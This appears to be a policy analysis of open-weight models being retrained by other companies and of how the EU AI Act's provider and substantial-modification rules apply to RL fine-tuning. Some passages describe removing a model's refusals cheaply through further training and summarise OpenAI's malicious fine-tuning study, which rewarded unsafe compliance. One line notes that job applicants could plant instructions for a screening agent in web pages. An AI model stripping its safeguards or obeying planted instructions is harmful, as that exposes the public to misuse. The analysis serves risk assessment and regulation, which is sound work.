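In August 2026, the legal AI company Harvey similarly announced Harvey Tenet, a legal model that it trained from Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. The training took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips and two months, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). That is roughly 216,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Harvey claims that Tenet beats both Kimi K3 and leading American models on long, complex legal tasks that it carries out as an agent. Harvey calls the work post-training, which could mean imitation, RL or both, so this is weaker evidence about RL than Composer is.

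### What the original developer can still do

Moonshot had most of its influence before it published the weights. Before release, a developer can choose the training data, test the model, write documentation for later users and set licence terms. In the licence for its K2 models, for example, Moonshot asks companies with very large commercial products to display the model's name. Terms like this can help customers learn where a model came from, but they do not oblige a company that trains the weights further to test the result.

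Some developers also try to hold back dangerous skills. In October 2026 Moonshot released an upgraded Kimi model and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). How long such a limit lasts depends on how the developer made it. Further training can cheaply remove the refusals of a model that has the skill but declines to use it. A congressional report estimated that cutting the refusal rate of the newest open model from Z.AI, also called Zhipu, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Adding a skill the model never learned should cost more, because the trainer has to supply the missing knowledge.

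After release, the developer can publish a warning or a better version and can sue over a breach of its licence, but it cannot recall the weights. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, but Moonshot cannot roll back copies of Kimi K2.5 on other people's machines. Cursor, not Moonshot, can withdraw Composer 2, because Cursor has kept the new weights to itself.

The developer also can't apply its own safety filters to weights that another company hosts. When Cursor ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench for comparison, OpenAI's filters blocked five tasks for one model and three for another. A company that hosts downloaded weights decides which filters to install, if any.

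The developer usually can't see later training either. Moonshot knew about Cursor's because the two companies had a commercial arrangement, which is unusual. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models in 2026 and found that use hard to track, because nobody who downloads weights needs a relationship with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the three companies they examined, had paid no Chinese developer and had no agreement with one. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined the models' origin, data and training, and possible copying from American models. Their main concern was dependence on China, but the developer of an American open model would be just as unable to see later training.

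Replacing a model found to be faulty can also take time. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but that one model inside a larger system might take up to six months to replace.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case in advance

A developer that cannot control later training can still try to predict its effects. In August 2025, OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. It trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result before deciding whether to release the original. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

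The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good RL software, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on chips, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. To remove the refusals, they ran RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on general tests held up. They then tried to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

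| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training | RL with a web browser and specialist questions | RL with a terminal and browser on 264 hacking puzzles |
| Effect | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
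| Compared with open models | Usually the best, by a small margin | Not compared |

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The nonprofit SecureBio helped with the outside biology tests, on which the trained gpt-oss scored about three to five points above R1 with a browser.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for a model that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the adversarially trained model was also below High. OpenAI released gpt-oss after Wallace and colleagues concluded that doing so might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

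The comparison with other open models disadvantaged gpt-oss more than is apparent. Wallace and colleagues could not train the other models in the same way, so they compared the most harmful version of gpt-oss with the others as downloaded. R1 or Kimi K2 might have matched it after similar training.

The study also checked one of OpenAI's precautions, which was to roughly halve some of the biology material in gpt-oss's pre-training data. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. With refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, so halving the material evidently made little difference.

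This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals in the released version, the main method used for earlier open-weight releases, because it tests the model an attacker would use.

### Why the estimate goes out of date

OpenAI's result estimated what its own researchers could train gpt-oss to do in mid-2025. The methods for training those same weights have changed since then.

The cybersecurity result looks the most fragile. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools, gave up on promising approaches or guessed. These are general weaknesses of agents and have little to do with hacking. Agentic RL has become better at correcting them, as the progress from DeepSWE to *SWE-TRACE* suggests.

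Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated from their results to estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought needing that many attempts would deter someone trying to attack live systems undetected, but would be feasible on a private copy of the software. Because RL learns from occasional successes, the estimate also gives a rough idea of how many of these puzzles the model might solve routinely after further training.

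The study's assumed budget is also out of date. If Kimi K2.5 cost about as much to train as DeepSeek-V3 (roughly $6 million), Cursor would have spent three times that, or $18 million, which is well above the budget of the study's attacker. Cursor also continued the pre-training, which the study did not try. Wallace and colleagues listed this omission, along with small training sets and simple tools, as a reason they might have underestimated the model. Cursor's experiment on the smaller model suggests that the omission could matter, because more pre-training on the subject made the later RL more productive.

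Time can also reduce the risk that a model adds. An attacker in December 2026 has no reason to start from gpt-oss when much stronger open models are available, so the *extra* risk from gpt-oss has probably fallen even if its worst case has risen. This is a good reason not to worry much about old models, but it doesn't justify approving each new one because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each adding little risk, could carry open models past the danger threshold.

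OpenAI ran its study once, voluntarily, before release. A law requiring such studies would have to specify whether a developer must repeat them as methods improve, and what it should do about a bad result after the weights have been widely downloaded.

### Why publish weights at all

Most companies that modify open weights want them for routine business tasks. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including one that summarises about 250,000 cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, says a company can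 train them on its own data and get more accurate answers at lower cost (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*).

Holding the weights also protects a company from its supplier. Unlike the customers who trained o4-mini, Harvey can run its model for as long as it likes. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American infrastructure, so it doesn't have to send guests' messages to Qwen's developer, Alibaba.

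Outside researchers rely heavily on open weights. A British team was able to test Anthropic's findings on reward hacking only because it could train Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS itself. Much of the public evidence about what RL does to a model comes from such projects. If only the largest developers could run them, regulators would have to trust the results those developers reported.

Many of the developers who modify these weights are too small to meet heavy legal requirements. The DeepSWE run cost about $18,000, and a study like OpenAI's, with specialist questions and outside testers, would probably cost far more. A rule requiring such a study after every training run would end most of the research and much of the harmless business use, while anyone planning an attack would ignore it.

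Critics of the companies also have a point. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always neglect security and safety for a lower upfront cost. The committees recommended a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. With either one, Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 at launch, at almost no cost to Cursor. Cursor, whose value VentureBeat put at $29.3 billion, could also have afforded to publish a set of misuse tests. It had more reason to do so than most companies that modify models, because its training had changed the model more than most of them will.

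## When does EU law make a company that modifies a general-purpose model its provider?

Cursor sells Composer 2 under its own name but started from weights that Moonshot trained. The EU AI Act puts the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. If Cursor rather than Moonshot is the provider, Cursor must document the model and perhaps assess its systemic risks. Otherwise, Cursor has no duties for the model, though it may have some for the product built around it.

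One of the Act's recitals mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but no article defines how much modification that takes. The European Commission addressed this in its guidelines on general-purpose models. It published them in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento.

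### The one-third criterion and the reasons for it

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider only if its modification "leads to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Because such a change is hard to measure, paragraph 60 of the final text (63 in the July version) adds an indicative criterion, under which the modifier counts as the provider if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. These criteria do not apply to a developer that retrains its own model.

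The Commission borrowed the general idea from EU product law. Under its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, a product can count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type, but not after smaller ones. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model enough that authorities and companies building on the model need new documentation. It also expects that much training to involve a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. The Commission adds that the original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would affect the risk.

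The criterion is a fraction so that it applies equally to large and small models. Training on a given amount of text takes compute in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same modification takes 100 times as much compute on a model 100 times the size. A fixed compute limit would cover modest changes to large models but exclude drastic changes to small ones.

The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its compute threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". In its general FAQ, it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It wants to spare the many companies that adapt models the paperwork meant for model developers. That aim is reasonable, and a compute threshold helps because a small company can usually tell at once that it is far below it.

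The Commission's reasoning fits RL only in part, because it assumes that changing a model substantially requires a lot of additional training data. DeepSWE's training used about 4,500 programming problems, and the model wrote most of the remaining training text itself. The copyright argument still holds, since a company that brings in so little outside material has little to disclose. But companies building on Qwen3-32B would want to know that its score for repairing software had nearly doubled, and Alibaba could have foreseen that increase only by trying similar training.

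The test appears not to have changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that has applied since 27 July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the package, lists no change to the rules for companies that modify models. The Commission has said it may revise its approach as technology and the market develop.

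### What a new provider has to do

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification. It adds information about its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it used for the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an EU representative. If it releases its version under a free and open-source licence, and the model is not a systemic-risk model, it doesn't need to provide the documentation or appoint a representative.

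A company that exceeds the one-third criterion has to test for dangerous capabilities only if its model is a systemic-risk model. If the original was one, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks.

A company can come under these rules without selling a model. Internal use is enough if it is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU. Airbnb, which uses customised Qwen models in customer support, could therefore be a provider if its training were large enough. The Act doesn't cover models that exist solely for scientific research.

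A company can become a provider without training anything. If a developer clearly excludes the EU when it releases a model, and another company builds that model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. A modifier should therefore read the original licence before calculating any compute.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many modifiers don't know how much compute went into the model they started from. If they cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate it either, the European Commission substitutes a fixed number for the original compute:

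- For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The first number would rise if the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, as it has the power to do.

For a very large model, the rule is much stricter when the original training compute is unknown. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and published that figure. Another company could then use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to modify the model without becoming its provider. That is 17 times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model built from scratch. If the developer hadn't disclosed the figure and it couldn't be estimated, the other company would become the provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a threshold 50 times lower.

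This gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for the model's training compute, which is probably good. They can't get whichever threshold suits them by claiming not to know it, because the fallback applies only if an estimate is impossible. An estimate is possible for most open-weight models, since anyone can count the parameters and the developer has often published the number of training tokens.

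Oddly, under the fallback thresholds, a company must use 100 times as much compute to become the provider of a systemic-risk model as to become the provider of an ordinary one. Harvey's two months on 150 B300 chips come to roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, if the chips ran at 30% of a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. If Harvey could not estimate the compute used to train Kimi K3, it would be a provider if Kimi K3 were an ordinary model, but not if Kimi K3 were a systemic-risk model.

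Even when a modifier can make an estimate, the margin of error is large. If the Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates applies to both the modification and the original model, a reported share of one-third could correspond to a true share of anywhere from 18% to 62%.

### How to count reinforcement learning

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, because the software must also calculate how each parameter contributed to the result. The guidelines use this figure in their formula for pre-training compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

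In RL, the model first has to write its attempts. If it generates G tokens and the trainer updates the weights on T of them, the total is about

C ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × T

If the trainer uses every attempt, G equals T, and the updates account for six of every eight operations, or 75%. If the model makes 100 attempts of equal length and the trainer uses only 10, the updates account for 60 of every 260 operations, so a company that counted only its updates would report 23% of the compute it used.

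The European Commission defines training compute in two ways, both in paragraph 115 of the final text. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. For a systemic-risk model, or to determine whether a model is one, a provider must count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Neither definition mentions RL, so a company has to work out for itself which parts of an RL run count under each.

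| Part of the run | Ordinary model | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts that the trainer uses | Unclear | Very probably counts |
| Generating attempts that the trainer discards | Probably does not count | Probably counts |
| Training a reward model to act as grader | Does not count | Does not count |
| Running a grader model | Unclear | Unclear |

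The entries for attempts in the cumulative column are based on an analogy with synthetic data. The Commission wants providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless the data is public. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. An attempt is also text that a model generates for training, so the same treatment seems right. But the example illustrates the cumulative definition. Under the narrower one, a company could argue that generating an attempt doesn't count because it changes no weights. The AI Office could reply that the update cannot happen without the attempt.

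Some RL attempts are neither clearly used nor clearly discarded. With GRPO, for example, if every attempt in a group fails, the software may still process the group as usual, but the scores don't change the model's weights. Agentic RL also involves running tools, web pages and test programs, mostly on ordinary servers, and the guidelines don't discuss this work.

The Commission explicitly excludes training reward models from the cumulative compute count but doesn't mention running them. A grader that reads every rollout may perform as many operations as the model that wrote it, or more if the grader is larger. Its scores contribute to the trained model's capabilities, so the general rule for the count suggests including the grader's operations.

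For the one-third criterion, the number of parameters cancels out, because it is the same for the original model and the modification. If all sampling counts, a modifier becomes the provider when

G + 3T > D

If the trainer uses every attempt, this means training on more than a quarter as many tokens as the original developer used. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so an outsider would need 3.7 trillion tokens of RL. That is 370 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, about 70 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

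The choice of definition matters more when the modifier discards most attempts. If it trains on one attempt in ten, it meets the criterion after generating 11.4 trillion tokens if all sampling counts, but after 49 trillion if only updates count. Few companies now train at a scale where the definition would change the result, but developers' RL budgets have grown quickly.

### Three training runs tested against the criterion

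DeepSeek and the DeepSWE team published chip-hours but not FLOP. The guidelines allow a provider to calculate FLOP by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed that the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100. The H800, a version of that chip for export to China, has about the same peak speed for this kind of work. V3's pre-training achieved about 35% of that peak. RL usually achieves less, so using 35% for the modifications probably overstates their compute.

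DeepSeek made R1 itself, but the table treats it as if an outsider had made it from DeepSeek's published weights. For Qwen3-32B, the calculation uses Alibaba's figure of about 36 trillion training tokens.

| | DeepSeek-R1, as if by an outsider | DeepSWE | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Kimi K2.5 |
| Original compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | Not known |
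| One-third of it | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | Not known |
| Published size of the modification | 147,000 H800 hours | 9,216 H100 hours | About three times the original compute |
| Modification at 35% of peak | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 | Not known |
| Share of the original | About 5.5% | About 0.2% | About 300% |
| Highest possible share, at 100% of peak | 16% | 0.5% | – |
| Main uncertainty | How busy the chips were, and whether R1-Zero counts | How busy the chips were | Cursor's own figure, with no breakdown |
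| Above one-third? | No | No | Yes |

R1 falls short of the criterion even though the inputs are rough. If the chips had run at their theoretical peak throughout, the share would still be only half of what is required. The true figure could be much lower than 5.5%. The total includes about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, which may not count because the Commission excludes experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them. Without R1-Zero, the share falls to about 1.7%. Estimating compute from tokens instead of chip-hours also gives a lower result. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, that run took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the estimate from its chip-hours. Only DeepSeek has the records needed to resolve the difference.

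R1 would exceed the *fallback* threshold for an ordinary model, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the same outsider doing the same training could have become a provider if DeepSeek had kept V3's size and training data secret. DeepSWE would stay below that threshold, although at 100% of peak it would almost reach it.

Cursor's figure could be far off without changing the result for Composer 2. It puts the base model's share of the total compute at a quarter, and that share would have to be more than three quarters for Cursor to fall below the criterion. Even if all of Cursor's compute had gone into RL, only one attempt in ten had been used, and only the compute for updates counted, the counted compute would be about 69% of the original model's, still about twice what the criterion requires. So Cursor is very probably the provider of Composer 2 in the EU. It can't use the open-source exemption because it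 doesn't release the weights.

Composer 2 may also be a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's cumulative count includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from. If Cursor added three times the compute of Kimi K2.5, the total for Composer 2 is four times that of Kimi K2.5, and it exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have reached that level after about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Outsiders can't be sure without Cursor's totals, but on these figures Cursor should at least have done the calculation. If Composer 2 is a systemic-risk model, Cursor would have to test it for the dangerous capabilities that its technical report leaves out.

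### Do successive rounds add up?

The guidelines have no rule for a company that modifies a model several times. If a company runs four rounds of RL in a year, each using 10% of the original compute, the total of 40% exceeds the one-third threshold, but no single round does. The sensible reading is that "the modification" means all the changes between the original model and the company's current version. Otherwise a company could avoid the criterion by splitting one large run into several small ones.

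The outcome is less clear when a different company carries out each round. If five companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, the last version has 3.7 times the training compute of the first, yet no company has added more than a third. Each could fairly say that it made a limited change to someone else's model, and the first developer could fairly say that it had nothing to do with the later training.

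A single small modification can also leave a systemic-risk model without anyone responsible for it. If an outsider adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that used 9 × 10^24, it adds only 22%, but the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under the one-third criterion, the outsider is not a provider and has no duty to notify anyone. It may well be a provider under the underlying test, however, because moving a model into the systemic-risk class looks like a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could close this gap by stating that any modifier whose training takes a model past 10^25 FLOP becomes its provider.

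### Who modifies the model when training runs through an API?

Customers use OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service through an API. They choose what to reward, but OpenAI keeps the weights. In a footnote on this kind of training, the European Commission says that who modifies the model should be assessed case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

That suggests OpenAI is the provider, but the Act's definition also covers a company that has a model developed and puts it on the market under its own name. In the FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission says that what matters is whose authority the training takes place under, and that this may depend partly on contracts. A customer that chooses every task, writes the grader and sells the result under its own brand looks a lot like a company that has had a model developed.

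The criterion will almost never make such a customer a provider, because the jobs are too small. The questionnaire job in OpenAI's guide would process about 33 million tokens in 20 steps. A job of that size would reach even the lower fallback threshold only if the model had about 125 trillion parameters, about 120 times as many as Kimi K2.5.

The answer matters more for OpenAI, because if it counts as the modifier, each customer's version is legally part of OpenAI's model. For a systemic-risk model, OpenAI's duty to keep assessing the risks would then cover every version. This seems the better reading for a service whose provider holds the weights and can switch the model off, but it would make OpenAI responsible for assessing an agent it trained with a private grader it has never seen.

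On Amazon's SageMaker, customers can download the weights of an open model, and that control suggests that the customer is the modified model's provider. Amazon didn't develop Qwen, one such model, and doesn't seem to be acting for Alibaba, which did. The answer is less clear for Microsoft's Foundry, where Microsoft trains OpenAI's models to customers' specifications. Three companies share that work, and which of them is responsible for the result may depend on their contracts.

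### Does the capability test catch cheap agentic training?

On a plain reading of the guidelines, a company could become the provider without meeting the one-third criterion. The test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and the criterion is only an indication of that. DeepSWE's gain in repairing software looks significant by ordinary standards, as does R1's gain in mathematics. Turning a chat model into an agent arguably also changes its purpose, and a change of purpose can make a product new under the Blue Guide.

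A company defending itself would also have good arguments. The guidelines use a compute threshold to define general-purpose models too, but they add that a model below it can still qualify if it is exceptionally capable. The section on modifiers has no such exception. The European Commission goes further in its general FAQ, writing that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that had read this and used only 0.2% of that compute would reasonably believe it had no duties, and the Commission would have trouble justifying a fine.

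The guidelines also define "significant" only by compute. A company applying the capability test would have to choose its own benchmarks and decide how large a gain counts as significant. Cursor could have found either a negligible gain or a very large one for Composer 2, depending on the benchmark it chose. In practice, agentic RL that uses little compute falls outside the rule for modifiers unless the Commission singles out a particular case.

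### The Commission can designate a model

The Commission can also decide to classify a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model, whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. Agentic RL is directly relevant because the Commission says in the Service Desk's FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

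The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, objective and detailed reasons. Safety measures such as filters would be a weak argument, because the Commission sees them as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that the model has none.

Designation avoids the main weakness of the one-third criterion, since a model that became highly autonomous after a week of training would be as eligible as one that took months. But the duties that follow from designation fall on the provider, so if the modifier used little compute, the Commission would first have to show that the modifier had become the provider by making a significant change. Evidence strong enough to designate the modified version would probably show this too, provided the original was clearly less capable.

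The standard for designation is also very high. DeepSWE's model became much better at repairing software, but it was never among the world's most advanced models. Similarly, a company could turn an average open-weight model into a competent agent for fraud or for attacks on poorly protected computers, and that agent may do real harm without coming close to the frontier.

The institutions that would handle a designation have only recently begun work. Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office and the panel will both depend heavily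 on what companies tell them or publish. A modifier that stays below the one-third threshold, and believes it is not a provider, has no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to tell the AI Office that its model exists.

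## When is further training a substantial modification of a high-risk system?

The AI Act's test for substantial modification of a high-risk system has no compute threshold, so a few hours of further training can be enough to meet it. A company that uses too little compute to become a model's provider may therefore still have to repeat the system's initial conformity assessment.

A system is the whole product, including the model, its standing instructions, the tools and data it can reach, the filters on its output and the arrangements for human supervision. The one-third criterion applies to models, while the test for systems is substantial modification.

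Most systems are not high-risk. The high-risk class covers certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components. It also covers sensitive uses the Act lists in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

### What makes a change substantial

Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

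1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The requirements cover areas such as risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. RL can affect several of these at once. Most RL is meant to improve something, but the definition leaves open whether an improvement "affects" compliance.

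Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the concept of substantial modification to the Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules. The guide treats a modified product as new when three conditions are all met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk is greater; and somebody then supplies the product or puts it into use. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under this approach, an update that leaves every risk the same or lower is not substantial. The Blue Guide isn't binding, but the AI Act borrowed the concept from EU product law, so a court would probably read "affects" in a similar way.

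Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series or contributed to it, though the views are Schnurr's own. All three companies would save money under a narrow definition of substantial modification, and Schnurr recommends that routine updates normally fall outside it. Schnurr also suggests a safeguard that the companies may like less, a periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

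### Who has to do what

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user continues to use it. According to Schnurr, the provider does not have to retest aspects that the change does not affect.

For a recruitment system, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only certain biometric systems may need an outside body to assess them. The provider therefore decides whether its training was a substantial modification and, if so, whether the modified system passes. A national authority can disagree later but does not approve the update in advance.

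Article 25 applies when somebody other than the provider makes the change. If a retailer buys a screening system and substantially modifies it with its own RL run, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified version and has to assess it. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that version but must help the retailer. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also allows fines for failing to cooperate.

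As Schnurr points out, the Act does not seem to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor may first hear of it when the retailer asks for the documents.

### One screening system, four changes

Schnurr's main example is a system that a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose the vendor built the system on a language model and assessed it for that purpose, and the model later changes in one of four ways. The details and figures below are invented.

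In the first version, the vendor planned the training in its initial assessment. Once a year, it will run RL on the past twelve months of applications, with a grader that compares the model's rankings with those of trained recruiters. The assessment also limits how much the results may change for any group of applicants. If the retrained model stays within these limits, the change is not substantial. If it exceeds them, for example by ranking older applicants much lower than before, the plan no longer covers the change, even though the vendor followed the training recipe exactly.

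In the second version, the vendor planned no changes in advance but now wants better accuracy. After a week of RL, the model agrees with recruiters in 86% of cases, up from 78%. The share of women it shortlists falls from 30% to 24%, while the share of men rises from 32% to 36%. Women were 94% as likely as men to be shortlisted before the update and are 67% as likely after it. This can easily happen if the grader learned from recruiters who preferred men. The Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, so the update clearly affects compliance, even though agreement with recruiters rose.

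If the gap between men and women had stayed the same, the update would probably be an ordinary improvement under the Blue Guide's approach. But the vendor has to measure the gap to know this, because an overall accuracy score would not show it.

The third version involves agentic RL. The vendor gives the system a web browser and an email account, and trains the model to fill a recruiter's interview calendar. The model now looks applicants up online, writes to them and turns some of them away. Schnurr mentions added tools and greater autonomy as a change that can affect compliance, and here they very likely do. The recruiter used to review a ranked list and now sees only the people given an interview. The model also reads web pages that nobody has checked for bias, and an applicant could hide instructions to it in one of them. The system's purpose has arguably changed too, from ranking applicants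 to selecting them.

A less obvious case is a system that had the browser and email account from the start but used them so badly that recruiters did the work themselves. RL could make it reliable without adding any features. This could be a substantial modification, because the Act requires human oversight to suit a system's level of autonomy. A vendor that only compared features would miss it. A vendor could also split the change in two by training the model to use tools in March, calling that an accuracy update, and connecting the tools in September. An authority should judge the two steps together, because neither has much effect without the other.

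In the fourth version, the vendor does no training, but the company that supplies the underlying model replaces it with a newer one that has had more RL. Schnurr considers a similar swap that significantly affects the system's accuracy, and concludes the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap. The swap can be a substantial modification of the screening system even if the new version is legally still the same model under the rules for general-purpose models.

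Vendors can't always avoid this by staying with the old version. When OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for retirement, any company with a product built on it had to find another model. A screening vendor in that position would have to test the whole system again on the supplier's timetable.

The 2026 amendments give such vendors some help. A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must now agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Read literally, this would require Alibaba to sign an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on downloaded Qwen weights. That seems unenforceable, since Alibaba will never have heard of some of these companies.

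### Training or testing on real applicants

A vendor may want to try a retrained model on some of its customers' applicants before switching everyone to it. Schnurr notes that such an A/B test could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. If it counts as deployment and the modification is substantial, the system needs a new conformity assessment before the test begins.

The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by an authority and the informed consent of the people involved. This matters more for agentic RL because the training itself may involve real actions. If the model emails actual applicants during its rollouts, they are dealing with a partly trained system that nobody has assessed. A vendor can avoid this by using simulated applicants, though the training will be less realistic.

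### General-purpose assistants have no baseline

The test for substantial modification compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed. Schnurr points out that a general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, usually has had no conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for the comparison. It also has no single intended purpose. Its developer could use RL to turn it into a capable agent without making a substantial modification, because it was never a high-risk system.

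Another part of Article 25 covers some of these cases. A company that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. A company that builds a tool on a chat assistant to rank CVs has clearly done this. The case is much less clear if the company gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in human resources start using it to compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold here could turn a great many ordinary users into providers.

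An agent may take on a high-risk purpose without anyone deliberately giving it one. For example, a manager might ask a retrained assistant to "sort out staffing for the new shop", and it might screen applicants without being told to. Schnurr thinks the rule is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and wants guidance on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the company using the agent.

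The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) begin to address this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents that coordinate linked actions as high-risk if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help establish that the staffing agent is high-risk, but there would still be no earlier assessment to compare it with.

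### How much future training can a provider plan for?

The definition of a substantial modification has an exception for planned changes, and Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system *and its performance* are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The definition seems to apply to an annual RL run with a separate release, and Article 43(4) to a model that updates itself from recruiters' daily feedback.

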